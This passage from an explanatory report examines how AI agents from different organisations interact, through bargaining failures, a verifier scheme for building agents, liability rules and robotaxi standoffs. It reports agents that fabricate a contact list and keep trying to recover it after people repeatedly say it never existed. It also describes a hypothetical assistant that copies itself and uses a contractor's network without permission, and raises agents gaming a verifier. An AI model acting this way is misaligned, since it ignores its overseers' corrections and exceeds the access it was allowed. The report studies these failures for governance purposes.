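The second type has happened in a public experiment. One agent invented a list of contacts and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed and become corrupted. They stopped their work and tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

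An organisation that runs all its own agents can inspect them, stop them and restore an earlier state. However, if a buyer's agent acts on an invented sales forecast and orders 1,000 parts from a supplier's agent, the buyer can restore its own records but cannot undo the supplier's purchases of steel. Gradient Institute recommends that organisations agree on testing, monitoring and dispute handling before their agents meet, as countries do for international flights. No such agreement exists on the open web, where an agent may not know who controls the agent it is dealing with. A cautious organisation can limit what its agent may do there, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, though much of the infrastructure for checking whether agents follow them does not exist yet.

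The reasoning about control is sound and does not depend on how capable the agents are. The examples show that the failures are possible but give little evidence of how common or costly such failures are. In *When AI agents interact*, a summary for businesses, Solomon (2026) advises organisations to evaluate interacting agents together as a system. A company can do this with its own agents but would need its suppliers' help to evaluate theirs.

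### What a common message format settles

In 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers find and communicate with each other. An agent publishes a "card", a short file that gives its name, its provider, its web address, the skills it offers and how a caller must prove its identity. Another agent can then send it a task. The protocol sets the format of the messages and the stages of a task, such as working, waiting for more information, completed or failed. Neither agent has to reveal its instructions or its reasoning.

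A fixed format can prevent some misunderstandings. The two copies of Grok 3 that mixed up rows and columns in the maze test would have had less trouble with a format that labelled both. Gradient Institute also recommends structured messages because they leave less room for secret collusion.

A shared communication standard, such as Matter for household devices, does not resolve opposed interests. Suppose an extra evening of heating would cost a landlord $4 and is worth $6 to the tenant. Any price in between would benefit both, but neither agent knows the other side's figure. To get a better price, the landlord's agent claims that the heating costs $7, and the tenant's agent claims that it is worth only $3. They make no deal, which leaves both sides worse off, even though every message was in the correct format.

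Better bargaining rules can help, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can in general secure every worthwhile trade when both sides have private information, either side may refuse, and nobody else puts in money. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, applies this result to landlords who would have to pay for insulation that cuts their tenants' bills. On this view, a public subsidy is the outside money that makes agreement possible.

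### Rules for the agents in one building

Ghoroghi proposes governing a building's agents with two levels of rules. The parties can change ordinary rules, such as the normal temperature range, by recorded consent. Entrenched rules protect people outside the negotiation, and changing one requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature. Agents can send commands to the equipment only through a separate program, the verifier, which simulates each proposed action and blocks it if it would break certain rules.

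In Ghoroghi's worked example, an office building's operator could earn money by making its tenants less comfortable. At 13:20 on a summer afternoon, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00. The building has 60 seconds to commit. Because the payment rises with the size of the cut, the operator's agent proposes to reduce cooling enough to save 150 kilowatts.

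The normal limit in the offices is 26°C. The tenants' agent has authority to raise it to 27°C in exchange for compensation, and agrees to. An entrenched rule sets a ceiling of 28°C, which neither agent can waive. The verifier's forecasts may be off by 1°C either way, so it adds 1°C to each forecast before checking it against the ceiling.

| | First plan | Revised plan | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power saved | 150 kW | 120 kW | – |
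| Forecast temperature on the hottest floor | 27.5°C | 26.9°C | 27°C |
| Forecast plus margin of error | 28.5°C | 27.9°C | 28°C |

The verifier rejects the first plan after four seconds and lists both violations. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and cut less power. The verifier approves this plan 47 seconds after the grid's request. If the operator thought the rejection was wrong, it could appeal to human auditors, who would examine the verifier's record of past errors. A party that lost out because of such an error would receive compensation. A permanent log records both plans, the tenants' consent, the rejection and the temperatures that followed.

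The verifier does not block everything. Auditors would check the building's carbon emissions against meter readings later and penalise persistent offenders, because emissions are hard to forecast and one afternoon adds little to them.

Nobody has tested the scheme, and the example passes only narrowly. If the forecast error were 1.2 degrees instead of 1, the revised plan would reach 28.1°C and fail too. Ghoroghi acknowledges that forecasts for real buildings are often less accurate than the one in the example. A district might also produce thousands of such requests at once, and sensors cannot measure many lease obligations, such as "reasonable" access. Agents that know the verifier's weaknesses could design plans to exploit them.

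It is also unclear who would set the 28°C ceiling, a choice Ghoroghi calls political, or whether tenants would trust an agent they did not commission. The verifier protects tenants from dangerous heat but does not check whether their agent got a fair price for the extra degree.

### Who pays when no agent was at fault

After an accident, the first difficulty may be finding out which agent did what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

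The householder agreed to the improvement but declined to read the details. The developers could have stopped their agents from trying default passwords, but it is unclear whose agent tried them. Arbel and colleagues want to resolve such cases by having the law connect every action by an agent to an identifiable person, much as banks must know who their customers are. They call this "thin" identity. An Agent2Agent card helps a little because it names a provider, but it need not name the person the agent is acting for.

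Good records would not settle every case. Suppose ten tenants' agents each switch on a 3-kilowatt heater on a cold evening, as their leases allow. The heaters draw 30 kilowatts in total, the building's 25-kilowatt supply fails, and medicine in a refrigerator spoils. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Here it would have, whichever tenant is sued, because the other nine heaters draw 27 kilowatts, which still exceeds the supply. A negligence claim also requires that somebody was careless, and a claim against a manufacturer usually requires a defective product. The owner of the medicine could therefore lose against every tenant and every manufacturer.

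The building's operator is a more promising defendant, because it could have limited the total load. Under Ghoroghi's scheme, a limit on peak power would be an entrenched rule, and the verifier would have refused the ninth heater. If it failed to, whoever ran the verifier would be responsible. A public street or the open web may have no such operator. Ghoroghi points out that AI regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, assesses systems and their providers one at a time, so ten compliant agents can still cause harm together. The companies involved could agree in advance how to share such losses, but outsiders who are harmed would not be part of that agreement.

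Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They want the law to penalise the agents directly, which requires a way to tell agents apart even when they copy themselves or merge, which they call "thick" identity. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would be legally valid only with its digital certificate. Since agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, the agents running the company would have reason to avoid incurring damages and to keep out agents with other aims.

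This would deter harm only if the A-corp had enough to lose. Its owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If no one was at fault, the victim might have a claim only on the A-corp's own assets, which could be small. In the heater example, certificates would prove that ten A-corps had each switched one on, but a court would still need a rule for dividing the loss among them.

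## Robotaxis from rival companies on the same street, 2025 to 2026

When ten heaters overload a building, it is hard to decide which of many agents to blame. A robotaxi standoff involves only two or three vehicles, and a bystander often films it, but it can still be hard to establish what happened.

### Three taxis in an Austin street

The standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla took place in Austin on 25 October 2026, according to *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs "Fight" for Position on Busy Street*, an article on the website of radio station 610 KONA. A Formula 1 race had brought extra taxi traffic to the city that weekend.

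Parked cars lined both sides of the street. The Waymo was heading in the same direction as the Tesla, a Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. World Journal reports that the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car, and 610 KONA reports that the Waymo drove around the Cybercab. The Waymo then met the Zoox coming the other way.

Accounts differ on which car backed up. In World Journal's version, the Zoox reversed little by little until a parked vehicle blocked it. The Waymo kept following it, although by then there was space to drive past. According to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese web portal 凤凰网, the Cybercab tried to reverse. Both cars may have done so. World Journal's version explains more, because the Zoox was directly in the Waymo's way. World Journal also notes that the video does not show whether the cars got free.

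The four sources for this encounter are weak, and none quotes a statement from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla. 610 KONA calls one of the companies "Waymore", and World Journal relies on the video and comments beneath it. The blog post *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls the encounter the first three-way standoff on film but adds no detail about who reversed.

One commenter suggested that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back, which is possible because the two ends look much alike. If so, the Waymo was following what its software had classified as a slow car ahead, and a rule about who gives way would not have helped. The public video does not show whether this happened, but Waymo could find out from its own recordings.

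### Other encounters in Austin

A Tesla and a Waymo met at a narrow gap in Austin in July 2025. Thompson (2025), in *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*, reports that the Tesla gave way after five minutes. Many viewers guessed that a remote operator had stepped in, but nobody confirmed it.

In February 2026 an oncoming Tesla swerved to avoid a Waymo that had turned into a road at a steep angle and appeared to cross the yellow lines. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) bases this account on an influencer's video, and Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Tesla published similar clips of its cars braking for a Waymo and an Avride, and Infobae reports that neither company answered questions about them.

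In early November, a Cybercab passenger photographed one Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car and another waiting behind his car. He said the first Waymo had turned right at the lights "directly into the wrong lane" (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

If these accounts are accurate, most of the encounters began when one car made a mistake that would have caused trouble for a human driver too. Only the July 2025 encounter, and perhaps the October 2026 one, looks like two cars behaving sensibly by their own rules and still blocking each other.

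### The narrow street as a game

A simple game illustrates how much time cars could lose in such meetings. Two cars reach a gap that only one can use, and each has to advance or wait. The times below are invented. If one car advances and the other waits, the first loses no time and the second loses 10 seconds. If both advance or both wait, each loses a minute.

| | Other car advances | Other car waits |
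|---|---|---|
| This car advances | 60 seconds each | This car 0, other car 10 |
| This car waits | This car 10, other car 0 | 60 seconds each |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which one car goes and the other yields. Either would be fine, but nothing in the table indicates which car should go. If the makers have not agreed on a rule, each car has to treat the other's choice as uncertain.

Let p be the probability that the other car advances. Advancing then costs 60p seconds on average, and waiting costs 10p + 60(1 − p). The two are equal when

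60p = 60 − 50p

which gives p = 6/11. If both cars advance with that probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, so this is a third equilibrium, and the only one in which both cars follow the same strategy. The cars need not toss coins. The result is the same if 6 in 11 of the cars in a city always advance, the rest always wait, and they meet at random.

The meeting fails if both cars make the same choice, which happens with probability

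(6/11)² + (5/11)² = 61/121

or about half the time. The average cost is 60 × 6/11, or 33 seconds a car. Under a convention that settled who goes first, one car would lose 10 seconds and the other none, an average of 5.

Longer delays from failed meetings do not make failure much rarer. If a failed meeting causes a five-minute delay, like the one in July 2025, p falls only to 0.51 and half of meetings still fail. The average delay rises to about two and a half minutes, while the delay under the convention is still 5 seconds.

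Most of the loss comes from miscoordination rather than opposed interests. If yielding caused no delay, it would not matter which car went first, but p would be 1/2 and half of the meetings would still fail, for an average loss of 30 seconds. The 10-second delay from yielding matters because it gives each company a reason to prefer a rule that favours its own cars.

### Rules, random waits and messages

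If the companies adopt the rule suggested for the one-lane bridge, that a northbound car goes before a southbound one, the southbound car loses 10 seconds by waiting and 60 by advancing, so it waits. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because a car that breaks it loses time. This makes the narrow street an easier problem than the restaurant bookings, where each assistant gained by grabbing tables whatever the other did.

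A rule works only if both cars can measure what it depends on. A rule that the car with more room behind it must reverse would save more time, but the Waymo in Austin may not have been able to detect what was parked behind the Zoox.

A company could also try to gain priority without an agreement by building cars that never yield. Once rivals learned this, their best response would be to yield, and the company's cars would lose no time to them. If two companies did this, their cars would lose a minute each time one company's car met the other's. Such a company would also need a separate rule for when two of its own cars meet.

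Random waiting lets one of two cars go first without anyone deciding which deserves to. Each car picks a random waiting time between 0 and 10 seconds and sets off when that time is up, unless the other car has already moved. On average the first car moves after 3.3 seconds. If a car takes one second to notice that the other has started, both set off in 19 per cent of attempts, and they then stop and try again. If each such stop adds 5 seconds, one car gets through after an average of 5.3 seconds, including repeated attempts.

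Under this scheme, a company could favour its own cars by shortening their waits, since a car that waits between 0 and 2 seconds will usually go before one that waits up to 10. If every company shortens the range to 2 seconds, the cars set off together in 75 per cent of attempts. The companies would therefore have to agree on the range as well.

Two cars with compatible radios could each send a random number, and the car with the higher number would go first. Few cars have such radios, and the companies would need a way to check that no company's cars always sent the highest number.

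| How the cars decide | First attempts that fail | Average loss, seconds a car |
|---|---|---|
| Each guesses, at the equilibrium above | 50% | 33 |
| Random waits of up to 10 seconds | 19% | About 10 |
| Shared priority rule | None | 5 |
| Exchange of random numbers | Almost none | 5, plus the time to send a message |

The table assumes that both cars recognise the situation. In October's encounter, that may have been the part that failed.

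### Three cars from one company

The Chinese post blames the Austin standoff on the inability of different companies' software to negotiate with each other. Judging by the game, identical software could do even worse. If two copies of the same program reach the gap in the same position and have no rule for breaking the tie, they make the same choice and fail every time, rather than half the time.

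Three Waymos blocked a street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. According to Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, one was facing uphill and had been in a minor collision with another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway. A third came from the opposite direction and stopped. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that the cars sat with their hazard lights flashing on a dead-end street, and that residents could not get out of their driveways. According to Hoodline (2025), a second video appears to show a Waymo employee arriving, but it is unclear how long the street was blocked.

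The episode shows that robotaxis from the same maker can also block each other. But it is not a clean test of which car gives way, because two of the cars had touched, and a car may have to stay put after a collision regardless of who made the other vehicle.

Waymo called the blockage a learning opportunity. One company can fix this kind of fault without a rival's agreement, as with the robots in a warehouse.

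### A power cut and a queue for help

Two weeks later, Waymo's fleet in San Francisco failed on a much larger scale. On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of the city, and traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends the car advice, which it typically follows, but does not steer it. According to a filing with California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, the cars wait until an assistant responds. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded the usual number, and response times grew.

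An example with invented figures shows how this can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars share 40 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. If each car asks for help about once an hour, the assistants have plenty of spare time. During a blackout, each car drives for five minutes, reaches a dark signal and asks for help again. The assistants can release only 40 cars a minute, so at any time about 200 cars are moving, 40 are receiving help, and 760 are stopped, each waiting about 19 minutes for an assistant.

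Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait to six and a half minutes but still leave 520 cars in the queue. About 167 assistants could clear the queue. The company could instead let cars cross without confirmation, which requires no extra staff but removes a safety check.

Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which held a hearing on the blackout, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising an investigation by *Fast Company* magazine, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since one car can stop repeatedly and Waymo's whole fleet in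 five cities numbered a little over 2,500 at about that time, according to Jacobs in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*.

People had to retrieve Waymos by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters. GSMinfo adds that six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. Waymo suspended the service after Mayor Daniel Lurie demanded that it do so.

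Some of the stopped cars blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford University's law school, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately. If three Waymos are stuck in a line and the request from the rear car arrived first, an assistant who answers requests in order will spend a minute advising a car that cannot move.

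### Incompatible rules compared with a shared fault

A standoff between brands happens when two cars from different companies meet in a narrow place, and it delays those cars and anyone behind them. With a shared fault, a single event can affect many cars from one company. Cars from different companies can therefore pass each other without trouble for months and then all stop on one evening.

Fortune (2026) reports that a prankster in San Francisco got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street. The cars got in each other's way even though they all belonged to one company.

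Dividing a city's robotaxis among several companies would limit how many cars a single fault could stop, but cars from different companies would meet more often. Suppose any company's software has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a blackout. If one company runs all 1,000 cars, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all stop. If two companies run 500 each and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all 1,000 stop falls to 1 per cent, but there is an 18 per cent chance that 500 do. Splitting the fleet therefore makes a total stoppage less likely without changing the average number of stopped cars, which is 100 in both cases.

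That gain disappears if the companies make the same design choice. Stopping when uncertain is an obvious choice for any maker, and each may hire only enough remote staff for an ordinary day. But having two companies also creates encounters between rivals, which make up about half of all encounters between robotaxis if the cars mix at random.

So far, faults shared across a single fleet appear to have done more harm than conflicts between brands. The known standoffs between brands delayed a few cars for minutes, while one fleet's failure obstructed emergency crews across a city. But mixed fleets are newer and smaller, so this could change.

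### Why the videos give no rate

A handful of videos cannot show how often robotaxis block each other, because people film long standoffs and ignore meetings that end in seconds. The clips also don't indicate whether rival cars have met thousands of times or millions.

The number of clips would probably rise even if the software stayed the same, because larger fleets have more chances to meet. Late in 2025, Austin had about 200 Waymos and 30 Teslas, according to Jacobs, which makes 6,000 possible pairs of one Waymo and one Tesla. Texas Standard reported about 300 Waymos there in 2026, and Tesla's robotaxi registrations across Texas passed 1,000 in late October, according to Alvarez. If 300 of those Teslas worked in Austin, there were 90,000 possible pairs, 15 times as many.

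Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*, a Texas blog post quoting a press report from July 2026, lists 113 crashes for Waymo, 24 for Avride, 20 for Tesla and 2 for Zoox in Austin since June 2025. These totals do not show whether any of the crashes were between robotaxis from different companies. They also do not allow a fair comparison of the companies, because they do not account for miles driven.

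Even a count of zero would prove little. Suppose 500,000 vehicles use a city's streets, 500 of them are rivals' robotaxis, and a Waymo is equally likely to crash with any of them. One crash in a thousand would involve a rival. If robotaxis encountered each other ten times as often because they work long hours in the same districts, only about one in 113 crashes would involve a rival.

The companies' safety claims rest on very different mileages. Tesla reported 3.3 million autonomous miles for its robotaxi service, while Waymo had driven more than 271 million by June 2026, according to Infobae. Alvarez reports that Waymo's own data show 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That is a substantial benefit if outside checks confirm it, but the figure does not cover standoffs, which injure nobody directly.

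In Austin's city database, robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25 per cent of the incidents reported between July 2023 and June 2026. This is a share of reported incidents, not trips, and it includes cases with no other robotaxi nearby. Calculating a useful rate for encounters between rival robotaxis would require company logs showing how often each company's cars met a rival's driverless car, how long each encounter lasted and how often remote staff intervened.

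### What regulators have required

Regulators have concentrated on emergencies, partly because a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. The ambulance took another route. An officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026), and officials said the delay did not significantly hinder the response. The Czech report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, from Centrum.cz, adds that firefighters reported up to five more Waymos blocking emergency routes nearby, so this event, like the power cut, affected several cars from the same fleet.

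Austin could do little about it, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. Since 28 May 2026, new state rules have required companies to have authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. The department can restrict, suspend or withdraw this authorisation. Texas Public Radio reports that companies must also prepare emergency plans with local police and take part in a public engagement portal. When a car is driving itself, its owner or the holder of the authorisation is liable for traffic offences, according to Centrum.cz.

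Since 1 July 2026, according to Centrum.cz, police in California can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody could have been hurt. The notice is not a fine, but the department can use it as grounds to limit or suspend a company's operations. Companies must also respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds and move their cars out of an area within two minutes of an order to close it.

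A two-minute limit would have been hard to meet during the power cut, when Waymo had nearly 1,600 stops of at least that length. A company can meet the limit on an ordinary day and still fail when hundreds of cars need help at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that companies could handle an earthquake, according to a news report reposted by LexisNexis. Lurie supports state and national standards for robotaxis in emergencies, GSMinfo reports.

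The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and other developers to explain by the end of July 2026 how they would keep their cars from blocking emergency crews, according to Off the Kuff. The companies have mostly dealt with officials directly. Zoox said it had trained emergency workers and city staff to handle its cars. Waymo declined to attend a public meeting in Austin about the blocked ambulance because it had already answered questions in private briefings, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

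These measures could shorten a standoff between cars from different companies, since a company that answers quickly can also move its car quickly. But they apply to each company separately and do not settle which car should reverse. A police officer could write a notice about a Waymo in the wrong lane, but it is less clear what offence has occurred when two cars each wait for the other, or which company should receive the notice.

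Remote staff do not fully solve this either. If Waymo's and Zoox's remote assistants cannot talk to each other, both may tell their cars to reverse, or both may tell them to go. A direct line between them would let them agree within seconds, without either company revealing how its software works. Regulators could also require companies to test their cars against each other before sharing a city. Four companies would have to test six pairings, or ten if each also tested against its own cars, and repeat the tests whenever one of them changed how its cars give way.
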